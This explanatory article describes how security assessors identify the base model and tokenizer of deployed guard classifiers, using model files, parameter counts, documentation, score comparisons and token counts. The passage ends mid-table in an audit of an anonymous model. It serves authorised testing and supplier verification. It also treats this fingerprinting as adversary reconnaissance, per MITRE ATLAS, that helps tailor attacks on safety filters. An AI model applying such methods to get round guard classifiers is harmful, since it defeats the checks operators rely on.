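# Identifying the Model Family and Tokenizer of a Deployed Guard Classifier

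## Guard models, their base models and their tokenizers

A guard model is a classifier that judges whether text entering or leaving another AI system is harmful or against policy. Companies run guard models alongside the large language models (LLMs, models that generate text) in their chatbots, coding assistants and other products, because an LLM's own safety training does not catch every harmful request. Moderation models, which screen posts and comments on websites, are also guard models.

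Developers usually build a guard model by taking a base model, a public model already trained on a large body of general text, and training it further on examples labelled safe or unsafe. Base models come in families, such as BERT, DeBERTa, Llama and Gemma. Each base model has a tokenizer, which normalises text and splits it into the units, called tokens, that the model reads. A security assessment of a deployed guard model may try to identify its base model and tokenizer, because the base model's published weaknesses, and tests suited to it, may also apply to the guard, though identifying the base model is not enough to show that they do.

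### Where a guard model sits

An input guard checks a user's message before the LLM receives it, and an output guard checks the LLM's answer before the user does. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that refuses the message if the input guard returns "unsafe" and passes it to the LLM if the guard returns "safe". The LLM may then answer or itself refuse, and an output guard may still withhold the answer. The output guard is there to catch harmful replies to manipulative prompts that looked harmless to both the input guard and the LLM. A product may use the same guard at both points, a different guard at each, or a guard at only one of them.

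*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Meta's first LLM-based guard, treats judging a question and judging an answer as slightly different tasks, because users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly supply it. The paper describes one model trained for both checks, and only the wording of the instruction determines which check it performs.

Agents, LLM systems that call tools and act over many steps, have created more points where a guard can run. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes how Meta runs a small classifier, Prompt Guard 2, on both users' prompts and untrusted data, such as a web page that an agent has just fetched. The baselines in *UniGuard* (2026) illustrate how the field has since divided. Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 check prompts and responses, AgentDoG checks the record of an agent's steps, and PolicyGuard and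 DynaGuard check for policy violations.

### Encoder classifiers and generative guards

An encoder classifier, such as one based on BERT or DeBERTa, processes the whole text at once, so its representation of each token draws on the words on both sides. A small final layer, the classification head, turns the result into a score for each class. Prompt Guard 2 is an encoder classifier that comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Chennabasappa and colleagues measured the time each took to classify 512 tokens of text on a data-centre GPU, and found 92.4 milliseconds for the larger model and 19.3 for the smaller.

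A generative guard is an LLM that writes its verdict as text. Llama Guard's input has four parts: the policy categories with their descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required output format. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds a second line with the codes of the violated categories. Both verdict words are single tokens in its tokenizer, so Inan and colleagues can use the probability of the first output token as a score. Because every request includes the policy, an operator can change the categories without changing the weights.

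That flexibility takes time and memory. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) puts the typical generative guard at 7 to 22 billion parameters. It reports a median latency below 30 milliseconds at 1,024 tokens for its own encoder guards, and below 10 milliseconds for the smallest. The developers were testing their own product, but one would expect such small models to be faster. Size is still a poor way to tell the types apart, because some generative guards are also small. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) presents generative guards with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

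The Stream variant in the same report fits neither description well. It puts a classification head on a generative base and classifies each token as the LLM produces it, so that an operator can stop a harmful answer partway through. A guard on a Qwen base may therefore generate its verdict as text or compute it with a classification head. An operator can also use a general-purpose LLM as a guard without fine-tuning, by giving it a moderation instruction. *UniGuard* includes GPT 5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in that role in its comparison, and for such a guard the base model and the guard are the same model.

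### Fine-tuning and the inherited tokenizer

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower task. The developer starts with the base model's weights and adjusts them slightly after each batch of labelled examples so that the correct label becomes more likely. The amount of new training can be small. Meta's team had 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, set aside a quarter of them for evaluation, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for 500 steps, about one pass through the data. The Qwen Team used over 1.19 million examples. In both cases, nearly everything the model has learned about language comes from the base model.

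Developers who fine-tune a base model into a guard model keep its tokenizer because the model's embedding table depends on it. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026), a study of fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers, explains that the tokenizer assigns each token a whole-number ID, which the model uses to look up a row of numbers in its embedding table. Suppose that ID 4,071 stands for "play" in the base model's vocabulary. Pre-training has filled row 4,071 with values that suit "play". If a developer swapped in a tokenizer in which 4,071 stood for "ing", the model would receive the values for "play" wherever the text had "ing", and its output would be close to nonsense. The model would have to learn the table again, and a few thousand labelled prompts would hardly be enough for that.

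A derivative is a guard or base model that someone has trained further, and it can be several generations removed from the original base model. For example, Yang and colleagues mention the Aegis series, which its developers tuned from Llama Guard, which was itself built on Llama 2. All three would normally share a tokenizer.

Guard models conventionally keep their base model's tokenizer, but nothing enforces this. Meta kept DeBERTa base models for Prompt Guard 2 but changed the tokenization to make the classifier harder to mislead with fragmented words or inserted spaces. An assessor who correctly identified the base model and downloaded its stock tokenizer would therefore get slightly different tokenization from what Meta deployed.

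### How a tokenizer cuts a word

Tokenizers can differ in how they prepare text before dividing it into tokens. They may normalise characters differently, and most then split the text into rough words. Later steps cannot join text across the boundaries between these words. Altıntaş and colleagues note that GPT-2's tokenizer always splits "we'll" into "we" and "'ll", while BLOOM's does not force that split. They also note that GPT-4's tokenizer breaks long numbers into groups of three digits, while others split them into single digits.

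The segmentation algorithm then splits each rough word into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The common algorithms differ in how they build the vocabulary, which happens once on training text, and in how they apply it to new text.

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in the training text into a new piece, until the vocabulary reaches the intended size. It splits a new word by applying the same merges in the same order. WordPiece also builds its vocabulary by merging, but it selects merges by how much they raise the likelihood of the training text. It splits a word by repeatedly taking the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of what remains, regardless of merge order. Unigram starts with a very large set of candidate pieces and discards those whose removal least worsens its fit to the training text. Each remaining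 piece has a probability, and Unigram splits a word into the sequence of pieces with the highest product of probabilities.

The word "replaying" illustrates the difference. The invented vocabulary in this example contains the single letters and the pieces below, but not the whole word.

| Piece | Probability (Unigram) | Merge that creates it (BPE) |
|---|---|---|
| re | 0.05 | 1st: r + e |
| ing | 0.04 | 3rd: in + g |
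| play | 0.03 | 6th: pl + ay |
| playing | 0.01 | 7th: play + ing |
| replay | 0.001 | 8th: re + play |

The 2nd, 4th and 5th merges produce the intermediate tokens "in", "pl" and "ay". We assume these and the single letters have probabilities too low to matter.

WordPiece's rule looks for the longest entry at the start of the word, finds "replay", and then finds "ing" in the remainder. The result is replay + ing. (Real WordPiece vocabularies put a mark on pieces that continue a word, which makes no difference here.)

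Unigram compares complete ways of splitting a word by multiplying the probabilities of the pieces. The product is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 for re + playing, 0.001 × 0.04 = 0.00004 for replay + ing, and 0.05 × 0.03 × 0.04 = 0.00006 for re + play + ing. Unigram picks re + playing by a wide margin because "replay" is a rare piece in this vocabulary.

BPE starts with the nine letters of "replaying" and, after six merges, has `re`, `play` and `ing`. The seventh merge joins `play` and `ing`. The eighth would join `re` and `play`, but `play` is no longer a separate token, so the result is `re` + `playing`. Swapping the seventh and eighth merges gives `replay` + `ing` with the same vocabulary, and removing both gives `re` + `play` + `ing`.

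Neither the vocabulary nor the name of the algorithm alone determines how a word is split. BPE and Unigram both happen to split this word into re + playing. Even an assessor who could see that split could only rule out WordPiece with this vocabulary, not choose between BPE and Unigram. Distinguishing tokenizers requires words that the candidates split differently.

Byte-level input does away with learned pieces. Computers store text as bytes, one for each basic Latin letter and two or more for most other characters. A model such as ByT5 uses these bytes as tokens, so "Replaying" becomes nine tokens. ByT5's vocabulary has 259 entries, compared with more than 256,000 for the largest in the *TokSuite* collection. GPT-2's tokenizer is also called byte-level, but in a different sense, because it runs BPE starting from bytes instead of characters. Other tokenizers use bytes only for characters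 missing from their vocabulary, and some replace such characters with an "unknown" token.

### What an assessor may claim to have identified

Saying that a guard uses Unigram is much less specific than saying that it is the 86-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2, and a report should make clear which claim the evidence supports. The least specific claim names only the segmentation algorithm. A claim about the exact tokenizer also covers the vocabulary, the merge order or probabilities, and the rules for normalising and pre-splitting text. Other claims identify a model family, a named guard, or an exact version, meaning one particular release with its weights and files.

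A model's exact version determines its family, tokenizer and tokenization algorithm. The exact tokenizer also determines the algorithm, but the algorithm identifies almost nothing else, since hundreds of models may share it. A model's family and tokenizer don't reliably identify each other. T5 and its multilingual sibling mT5 belong to one family, but mT5's vocabulary is about eight times as large. Meta reused GPT-2's tokenizer for its OPT models, so a classifier that uses this tokenizer could belong to at least two families. Similarly, MPT-7B-8k and Pythia took their tokenizer from GPT-NeoX-20B.

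A product name can also leave the base model and tokenizer undetermined. For example, Stepanov and Smechov released Opir on four encoder bases, some English and some multilingual.

Knowing a guard's developer and base model isn't enough to predict its performance, because versions can differ greatly, as Meta's own figures show. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta fine-tuned the first Prompt Guard from mDeBERTa-v3-base, which has 86 million parameters. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model also has an mDeBERTa base of that size. Chennabasappa and colleagues compared the two on a private set of English jailbreak prompts (attempts to talk an LLM out of its restrictions), with thresholds at which each flagged 1% of benign prompts. The first version caught 21.2% of the attacks and the second caught 97.5%. Over all thresholds taken together, the two ranked attacks above benign prompts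 about equally well (0.987 for the first version and 0.98 for the second, where 1 is perfect), so the difference lies in how their scores behave at a strict threshold. Meta ran the test itself, and because it had changed the training data, training objective, task scope and tokenization all at once, we can't tell from this comparison which change mattered.

Knowing a guard model's exact version does not reveal which settings the operator chose. Qwen3Guard's generative variant has a third label, "controversial", which an operator may count as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The 8-billion-parameter version was tested in both modes with the same weights and tokenizer, and scored on F1, a measure that combines missed harms and false alarms. On a set of test prompts from Aegis, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation set, it scored 68.8 in strict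 mode and 81.3 in loose mode.

### Why assessments ask

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains public catalogues of attack techniques that security teams use to plan tests and describe incidents. Its catalogue for AI systems, *ATLAS* (2026), has an entry called "Discover AI Model Family" (AML.T0014). According to the entry, an adversary may find the family in documentation, or may send carefully constructed examples and categorise the model by its responses. MITRE adds that knowing the family can help an adversary "identify means of attacking the model and help tailor the attack".

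In other entries, MITRE describes fine-tuning as the most common way organisations rely on open-source models, and notes that an attacker who knows the target's underlying architecture can build a more realistic stand-in for it. An attack that works on the stand-in may then work on the target, if the two are similar enough. The entry on model families has no measurement of how similar a shared base makes them, which is the central question for guard models. The Prompt Guard figures are a reason not to assume they are similar enough.

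MITRE grades the technique's maturity as "Feasible", while many other entries are graded "Demonstrated" or "Realized". This is a reason for some caution about presenting model identification as an everyday threat. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of countermeasures, only repeats the text of MITRE's *Discover AI Model Family* page and has not yet linked any artifacts to the technique.

### What an assessor can see

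How much an assessor can establish depends first on their level of access. An assessor who has the weights, configuration and tokenizer files can identify the model mostly by reading and comparing them. All the other levels are forms of black-box access, in which the assessor can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the weights, files or code.

The most informative of these provides scores. Opir's safe/unsafe classifier gives a confidence value with its verdict, and small shifts in such a value can reveal differences that do not change the verdict. Operators sometimes disclose scores unintentionally. MITRE's neighbouring entry, *Discover AI Model Outputs*, covers class scores that appear in logs or in a service's responses although the system does not need them there and they were not intended for users.

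With a hard label, the assessor sees only the chosen class. A two-way verdict carries at most one bit of information, so separating ten candidates takes at least four queries, even if each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates. Real inputs rarely split the candidates that evenly, because most guards agree on most texts by design, and a query on which all candidates agree does not help identify which one is running.

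An ordinary user of a finished product has the least information, seeing only a refusal or an answer. A refusal may come from the input guard, the LLM's own training or the output guard, and the user often cannot tell which. Yang and colleagues treat this as one of the central obstacles to identifying a guard. An answer is clearer in one respect, because it means that every component that could block the text let it through.

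Which of these views is available usually depends on who is asking. For example, a company that has bought a moderation service and wants to check the supplier's claims has a single named candidate and a yes-or-no question. Its contract lets it request documentation, version numbers and perhaps the files. If the supplier says the product is a particular release and the evidence suggests it is a different one, the mismatch is a finding regardless of its security implications.

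An authorised outside tester may start with no candidate and only the public interface. The tester has to assemble a candidate set, the list of known models to compare with the unknown one, and allow for the possibility that none of them matches, because the guard may be a private model or a derivative that differs greatly from its parent. The tester also needs to check whom the permission covers, since the product's operator may be renting the guard from another company that has not agreed to the testing. The tester can also ask the client about the guard, and if the client provides a model name and a tokenizer file, there may be little left to infer from outside.

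## Identification from files and documentation

Developers publish most open guards on the website Hugging Face, where each model's repository contains its weights, configuration files and a model card, which is the developer's description of the model. When the card and the files disagree, the files are better evidence. Software has to load them, so a serious error in a configuration file tends to stop the model from working, while an error in the card can go unnoticed for years.

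### What each file records

Two fields in the configuration file, `config.json`, identify the type of network. `model_type` gives the architecture, such as `deberta-v2` or `llama`, and `architectures` gives the software class that runs the network. A class name ending in `ForSequenceClassification` indicates a classification head, and one ending in `ForCausalLM` indicates a model that generates text. The class name describes the network, not how the guard uses it. For example, the generative guard *HaloGuard1 Gen 4B* accepts only text, but its class, `Qwen3_5ForConditionalGeneration`, is for an architecture that can also process images.

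Some repositories also contain code. OpenSafetyLab's *MD-Judge-v0_2-internlm2_7b*, for example, has a `custom_code` tag and its own Python configuration file. An assessor has to read this code along with the settings, because it can change what the settings do.

The main tokenizer file is `tokenizer.json`, and its first sections follow the order of processing. The `normalizer` section lists changes to the characters, such as lowercasing or removing accents. The `pre_tokenizer` section sets the rules for splitting text into rough words. The `model` section normally has a `type` entry of `BPE`, `WordPiece` or `Unigram`. If the entry is missing, the assessor can still recognise BPE by its list of merges and Unigram by the score beside each piece. Normalisation can be harder to read because some files store the character replacements as an encoded table. The assessor can instead run the tokenizer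 on sample text and look at the result.

The model card may begin with metadata that includes a `base_model` field. For The Inference Loop's *vektor-guard-v2* (2026), an encoder guard against prompt injection (text that tries to override an LLM's instructions), both this field and the card's text list ModernBERT-large as the base model. ModernBERT's tokenizer uses BPE, so the assessor only has to check that the guard's `tokenizer.json` matches the base model's.

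### Prompt Guard 86M as a worked example

Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* is an encoder with a classification head. Its configuration lists the class as `DebertaV2ForSequenceClassification` and the model type as `deberta-v2`. A reader could mistake it for a small Llama from the public metadata, which has no `base_model` field but does have the tags `llama` and `llama-3` and a Llama 3.1 licence. The Llama tags only reflect Meta's branding and licence.

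The label `deberta-v2` doesn't identify the base model either. Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3 models use the same label, and their English and multilingual versions have different vocabularies. The special tokens, which mark things like the start of a text or an unknown character, could also mislead an assessor because they have the same names as those in BERT, which uses WordPiece. ModernBERT uses these names with a BPE tokenizer, and the multilingual DeBERTa, mDeBERTa-v3-base, uses them with a Unigram tokenizer.

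The parameter count in the metadata, 278,811,651, is more useful. The public configuration of mDeBERTa-v3-base has twelve layers, a width of 768 and an embedding table with 251,000 rows. Prompt Guard sorts text into three classes (benign, injection and jailbreak), which sets the size of its classification head.

| Part of the network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Embedding table (251,000 × 768) | 192,768,000 |
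| Twelve layers, position table and normalisation weights | 85,450,752 |
| Pooling layer (768 × 768 + 768) | 590,592 |
| Head for three classes (768 × 3 + 3) | 2,307 |
| Total | 278,811,651 |

The sum matches the metadata exactly. With the 128,100-row table of the English DeBERTa-v3-base, the total would be about 184.4 million. An exact match is strong evidence about the network's shape, but someone could have changed the tokenizer's contents without changing the number of rows.

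Microsoft's Azure catalogue reproduces a model card, which it attributes to Meta, for *Prompt Guard 86M*. The card confirms the base model and lists 86 million "backbone" parameters and 192 million word-embedding parameters. The "86M" in the name therefore excludes the word embeddings, which make up more than two thirds of the model's parameters.

The metadata doesn't include the segmentation algorithm. It lists `tokenizer.json`, but an assessor has to apply to Meta for access to the files, giving a name, date of birth and affiliation. Until Meta grants access, the assessor can infer from the base model that the algorithm is Unigram. This is a good inference here, but the same reasoning would miss Meta's changes to the tokenizer in Prompt Guard 2.

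The metadata also gives the repository's current commit hash, which begins `1209add` and identifies one exact state of the files. Meta created the repository in July 2024 and last changed it in November 2025. The repository takes up 2.25 GB, about twice the size of the current weights, so its history may hold a second set of weights. A report that names only "Prompt Guard 86M" could therefore be ambiguous about which set it means.

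File sizes can help an assessor identify the base model. The listing for Katanemo's *Arch-Guard* has a `deberta-v2` tag and a 1.12 GB weights file. At four bytes per parameter, that is about 280 million parameters, which fits Microsoft's mDeBERTa-v3-base and is far too many for the English version. Both Arch-Guard and Prompt Guard have an English language tag, which would wrongly suggest the English version. An assessor can't tell from the listing whether Katanemo started from Microsoft's model or from Prompt Guard, since both would produce a file of this size.

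### Guards and their base models

According to its model card, NVIDIA's *Aegis-AI-Content-Safety-LlamaGuard-LLM-Defensive-1.0* is descended from Llama 2 7B through Llama Guard. Two later NVIDIA models, *Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2* (previously called Llama-3.1-NemoGuard-8B-ContentSafety) and *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3* (2025), use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as their base.

NVIDIA released V2 as a LoRA adapter, a small set of weight changes that the operator applies to the base model. The adapter doesn't work without the base model, so the documentation has to name that model. NVIDIA also lists the parts of the network that the adapter changes, and the input embedding table isn't among them. V2 therefore looks up its tokens in Llama's original table, which is about the strongest evidence documentation can provide that it inherited Llama's tokenizer.

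Meta's page for *Llama Guard 4 12B* has a `llama4` tag and licence. The tag alone may be weak evidence of the base model, as it is for Prompt Guard, but NVIDIA's catalogue entry, *llama guard 4 12b*, specifically describes a model pruned from Llama 4 Scout. Scout passes every token through one shared expert sub-network and also routes it to some of many others, and the guard keeps only the shared one. A pruned guard can therefore have far fewer parameters than its base model, so an assessor who matched models by size would miss the connection.

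*AprielGuard* (2025), from ServiceNow's SLAM Lab, describes an 8-billion-parameter guard derived from a "downscaled variant" of the base model used for Apriel-1.5-15B-Thinker. The paper identifies the lineage but not a public checkpoint (a saved set of weights) that an assessor could download and compare.

A guard's name can also stay the same while its base model changes. The first version of MD-Judge is built on Mistral-7B (OpenSafetyLab, *MD-Judge for Salad-Bench*, 2024), while version 0.2 is built on internlm2-7b-chat (OpenSafetyLab, *MD-Judge-v0.2-internlm2_7b*). Google's ShieldGemma changed in both base model and purpose. The first generation is built on Gemma 2 and comes in three sizes (Google DeepMind, *ShieldGemma 2*), and the second is an image classifier built on Gemma 3 (Google DeepMind, *ShieldGemma 2*; Google, *ShieldGemma 2 model card*).

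The table also includes both guard sizes covered by Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* card. The developer pages give base models but not segmentation algorithms, so the algorithm column describes the base model's public tokenizer. The assessor should confirm the algorithm in the guard's own file.

| Guard | Type | Developer | Base model | Base tokenizer's algorithm | Evidence for the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
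| Prompt Guard 86M | Encoder | Meta | mDeBERTa-v3-base | Unigram | Card text and parameter count |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M | Encoder | Meta | mDeBERTa-v3-base | Unigram, since modified by Meta | Card |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M | Encoder | Meta | DeBERTa-v3-xsmall | Unigram, since modified by Meta | Card |
| vektor-guard-v2 | Encoder | The Inference Loop | ModernBERT-large | BPE | `base_model` field and card text |
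| ShieldGemma 1 | Generative | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 | BPE | Product page |
| ShieldGemma 2 (images) | Generative | Google | Gemma 3 4B | BPE | Card |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Generative | Meta | Llama 4 Scout, pruned | BPE | NVIDIA's catalogue; `llama4` tag on Meta's page |
| Aegis Defensive 1.0 | Generative | NVIDIA | Llama Guard (Llama 2 7B) | BPE | Card |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | Generative | NVIDIA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | BPE | Card |
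| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | Generative | NVIDIA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | BPE | Catalogue entry |
| MD-Judge v0.1 | Generative | OpenSafetyLab | Mistral-7B | BPE | Card |
| MD-Judge v0.2 | Generative | OpenSafetyLab | internlm2-7b-chat | BPE | Card |

All the generative guards in the table use BPE tokenizers, so knowing that one of them uses BPE barely helps an assessor tell which it is. Their vocabularies differ widely in size, however. Llama 2's has 32,000 entries, Llama 3's about 128,000 and Gemma 3's about 262,000.

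### Misleading names and labels

Developers often describe a tokenizer as "SentencePiece", but the name doesn't identify the algorithm, because SentencePiece is a library that can train either a BPE or a Unigram tokenizer. Gemma and Llama 2 use SentencePiece with BPE, and mDeBERTa uses it with Unigram. The SentencePiece file records the algorithm, as does the `type` entry in a converted `tokenizer.json`.

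The architecture label is also not enough to identify the tokenizer. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models both have the type `llama`, but Meta changed the tokenizer for Llama 3. The first Aegis guard and Nemotron Safety Guard V2 can therefore have the same architecture label and split the same sentence differently.

Even a developer's own model card can link to the wrong model. In the Prompt Guard 2 card, Meta links the words "mDeBERTa-base" to Microsoft's `deberta-base`, the original English DeBERTa, which uses GPT-2's BPE tokenizer. The table in the same card correctly lists `mdeberta-v3`. Someone who followed the link would get the language coverage, vocabulary and tokenization algorithm wrong. Google's card for ShieldGemma 2 has a milder inconsistency. Its `base_model` field names the pre-trained Gemma 3 checkpoint, while its text names the instruction-tuned one. The two share a vocabulary, so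 the difference matters for comparing weights but hardly for identifying the tokenizer.

Research papers are less reliable still, because their authors describe other people's guards. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, compared their own detection method with four public guards and described each in an appendix. The descriptions don't hold up well against the developers' documentation:

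- They describe ShieldGemma-2 as a Gemma-2-based classifier of prompts and responses. Google's ShieldGemma 2 is an image classifier with a Gemma 3 base. Their benchmarks contain text and they cite the paper on the first ShieldGemma, so they may have tested that one.
- They describe "Aegis-AI-Content-Safety-Defense-2.0" as a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B. NVIDIA's first Aegis guard has a Llama 2 7B base, and the guard it trained on its second Aegis dataset has a Llama 3.1 8B base. The description mixes the two, and they have different tokenizers.
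- They call Llama Guard 3 the latest public release in Meta's series, although Llama Guard 4 was already out.
- They give Mistral-7B as MD-Judge's base, which is correct for v0.1 and wrong for v0.2. They don't give the version.

These errors don't affect how the new detection method works, but they make it hard to know which guards it was compared with. An assessor who copied the list into a candidate set would look for the wrong tokenizer in at least one case. Secondhand descriptions can also be accurate. *AprielGuard*, for example, describes ShieldGemma-9B and Prompt Guard 2 the same way the developers' pages do. An assessor can tell which descriptions are accurate only by checking them.

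### What hosted services disclose

When a hosted service runs a public guard under the guard's own name, the documentation usually identifies the base model, as NVIDIA's catalogue does for Llama Guard 4 and for NVIDIA's own v3 guard. Release dates are less useful for identifying a version because they can differ between platforms. For the v3 guard, NVIDIA lists 1 August 2025 for Hugging Face and 28 October 2025 for its own catalogue.

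Companies say less about their proprietary moderation services. *AprielGuard* lists three widely used ones: OpenAI's moderation service, Google's Perspective API and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety.

OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its `omni-moderation-latest` model was based on GPT-4o. The moderation model probably uses GPT-4o's public BPE tokenizer, but OpenAI didn't confirm this in the announcement. Because the name says only "latest", OpenAI could also substitute a newer model without changing it.

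*A New Generation of Perspective API*, a 2022 paper by Google researchers, describes a multilingual model that reads characters directly instead of pieces from a fixed vocabulary, so the choice between BPE, WordPiece and Unigram doesn't arise. The service may have changed since then, so the paper can't establish which model runs today.

Microsoft has described the content filter in its Azure OpenAI service as an ensemble of classification models. That description doesn't name a base model or a tokenizer, and an ensemble may use several of each.

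A licence notice may provide a clue when the technical documentation doesn't. Under the licence in Meta's Prompt Guard repository, anyone who offers a product or service containing Llama materials must display "Built with Llama" on a related website, interface, blog post, about page or product documentation. The notice could refer to the chatbot and not the guard. Even if it refers to the guard, the tokenizer may not be Llama's, because Prompt Guard has the same licence but is based on DeBERTa.

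### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product, and an AI bill of materials extends the list to models and datasets. A customer can ask a supplier for one. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, both supported AI models by 2024.

In CycloneDX, a model is a component with a name, version, supplier, licence and file hashes. An attached model card can record the task, architecture family, specific architecture, training datasets, and the kinds of input and output. The base model would naturally be listed in the "pedigree" entry, which can record the components the model descends from. SPDX 3.0 can also record that one item descends from another, and its AI profile has fields for the type of model, its training, data preprocessing, known limitations and decision thresholds.

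Neither CycloneDX 1.6 nor SPDX 3.0 has a dedicated field for the tokenizer. A supplier can list `tokenizer.json` as a separate file with its own hash, and an assessor should ask for this, because a bill of materials can conform to either format without mentioning the tokenizer. Most of the other useful fields are also optional. A bill of materials is the supplier's own statement about the product, and it repeats any mistakes the supplier copied from the model card.

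### Checking that the documented model is the one running

A file hash is a short value that software computes from a file's contents, and any change to the file changes the hash. If the SHA-256 hashes of the deployed weights and tokenizer match those of the published files, the files are identical. Meta's Prompt Guard repository includes a file of MD5 hashes, an older type that is adequate for detecting accidental damage but not deliberate substitution.

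A hash mismatch doesn't prove that the model is different, since operators often convert models to run faster. NVIDIA offers Safety Guard V2 both as an adapter and as an optimised engine inside a software container, and their files are unlikely to have the same hashes. A match identifies the copy on the disk, but the assessor still has to establish that the service loads it.

Version pinning means loading one particular commit of a model. The sample code in Meta's Prompt Guard 2 card loads the model by name alone, which downloads whatever version is current. Two servers built from this code in different months could therefore run different files. Protect AI's page *nvidia / Aegis-AI-Content-Safety-LlamaGuard-Defensive-1.0* lists commits to NVIDIA's first Aegis guard that delete adapter files and correct the prompt template. The template is the fixed text that surrounds each message, so an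 operator who copied the earlier version may get different verdicts from the same weights.

Product names are weaker evidence of which model is deployed than commits are. *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, on Meta's developer site, tells developers to move from the first Prompt Guard to the second. The first version's download counter stood at about 4.5 million after its last change in November 2025, so many developers may not have moved. A supplier's statement that it uses "Prompt Guard" could therefore mean either version.

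If the assessor can query the service and run the documented model locally, the most direct check is to send the same ordinary texts to both and compare the scores. Different hardware may change the same model's scores slightly, and lower numerical precision can widen the gap, but the scores should still track each other closely from text to text. Texts with middling scores are the most useful, because two unrelated guards could easily agree on clear cases like the three examples in The Inference Loop's card, which all score 0.998 or 0.999.

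Hard labels require many more texts. Suppose a different guard would give the same label as the documented one on 95% of ordinary texts. If the texts are independent, it would match on all of 20 texts with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. It takes 90 texts to bring that probability below 1%. A closely related derivative might agree on 99% of texts, in which case it takes 459.

The local copy also needs the same settings. Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens at a time, and Meta advises operators to split longer texts into segments but leaves them to choose where to cut and how to combine the scores. When ServiceNow's researchers tested the model for *AprielGuard*, they used overlapping segments and kept the highest score. An operator who averaged the scores would get different results from the same weights. For generative guards, the settings also include the wording of the policy. Google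 warns that ShieldGemma 2 is "highly sensitive" to how the user describes the safety principles.

Short, plain texts are therefore a good first test. If the results from the service and the local copy match on these but not on long texts, the operator probably splits or shortens text differently. If the results differ only on texts with accented letters or unusual spacing, the service may be cleaning its input before tokenizing it. The model's documentation won't mention this step if the operator added it later.

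The comparison can also reveal additional filters. An operator may run a banned-word filter or a second classifier alongside the documented guard and return a single verdict. The service will then flag some texts that the local copy scores as clearly safe, and any threshold change that removes these disagreements will create others. Agreement on ordinary texts can't rule out a filter that responds only to rare topics, so the assessor still has to ask the operator for a description of the whole system.

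A successful comparison applies only to the day of the test, because a provider can replace the model behind an unchanged name and address without telling customers. An assessor who keeps the test texts and their scores can repeat the comparison later. A sudden shift in scores across many texts would show that something has changed, even if the documentation has not.

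## Identification from token counts and service settings

An assessor who can't get the files may still learn something about the tokenizer from a hosted service's replies. Many LLM services charge by the token, so they report how many tokens each input used. The assessor can send the same ordinary texts to the unknown service and to a known model, then compare the counts to test whether the two share a tokenizer. Published settings, such as the longest input a service accepts, can narrow the list of candidates before this test.

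### Why the difference should be constant

The reported count usually covers more than the user's text. A chat service puts a hidden prompt in front of that text, and a generative guard does the same with its policy. Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, writes the count as a sum. Let T(x) be the number of tokens that tokenizer T makes from text x, s the hidden prompt and u the user's text:

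count(u) = T(s) + T(u)

Suppose services A and B use the same tokenizer but have different hidden prompts. If both receive the text u, T(u) appears in both counts and cancels:

count_A(u) − count_B(u) = T(s_A) − T(s_B)

The right-hand side doesn't contain u, so the difference should be the same for a greeting, a paragraph of Chinese and a block of code.

If B instead uses another tokenizer, T′, the difference becomes:

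count_A(u) − count_B(u) = T(s_A) − T′(s_B) + [T(u) − T′(u)]

The part in brackets normally changes from text to text, but on short texts it may not change enough to notice. In the "replaying" example, the invented vocabulary gave replay + ing under one rule and re + playing under another. Both splits have two tokens, so a count could not distinguish them. If two tokenizers' counts differ by 3% on average, they will often agree exactly on a ten-token text but differ by about three tokens on a hundred-token text.

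The derivation needs several assumptions:

- The tokenizer always splits the same text in the same way, and the hidden prompt stays fixed. A prompt that includes the time of day could change in length between requests.
- The tokenizer never joins the end of the hidden prompt to the start of the user's text. If the prompt ended in "re" and the user's text began with "play", a tokenizer might produce one token where the sum predicts two. A fixed marker between them prevents this.
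- The service reports the true count from the model's own tokenizer.
- The service passes on the user's text unchanged. Cutting long texts or removing extra spaces would break the sum.

A varying difference means the tokenizers differ or one of these assumptions is false. Xi treats any of those outcomes as ruling out the same underlying model, which seems too strong. Two copies of one model would fail the test if only one had a changing date in its prompt.

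A constant difference also doesn't prove that two tokenizers are the same. The derivation shows only that a shared tokenizer produces a constant difference. Two different tokenizers could produce one too if they happened to give the same counts on every text in the test, which could easily happen with closely related tokenizers. For example, Prompt Guard 2's modified tokenizer and the stock version might give the same counts on ordinary prose.

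For an open guard model, the assessor can count T(u) locally with only the candidate's tokenizer file, without a second service. The assessor then checks whether the service's count exceeds the local count by a fixed amount. The tokenizer runs without the model, so once the assessor has the service's counts, comparing dozens of candidates takes almost no compute.

### The Ox Alpha audit

On 20 August 2026, a free chat model called Ox Alpha, from an anonymous developer, appeared on OpenRouter, a platform that offers many companies' models through one interface. On 23 August, Xi compared Ox Alpha's published settings with those of the 422 entries in the platform's catalogue, adding one requirement at a time.

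| Setting added to the match | Entries left |
|---|---|
| None | 422 |
| Context window of 1,048,576 tokens | 48 |
| Maximum output of 131,072 tokens | 6 |
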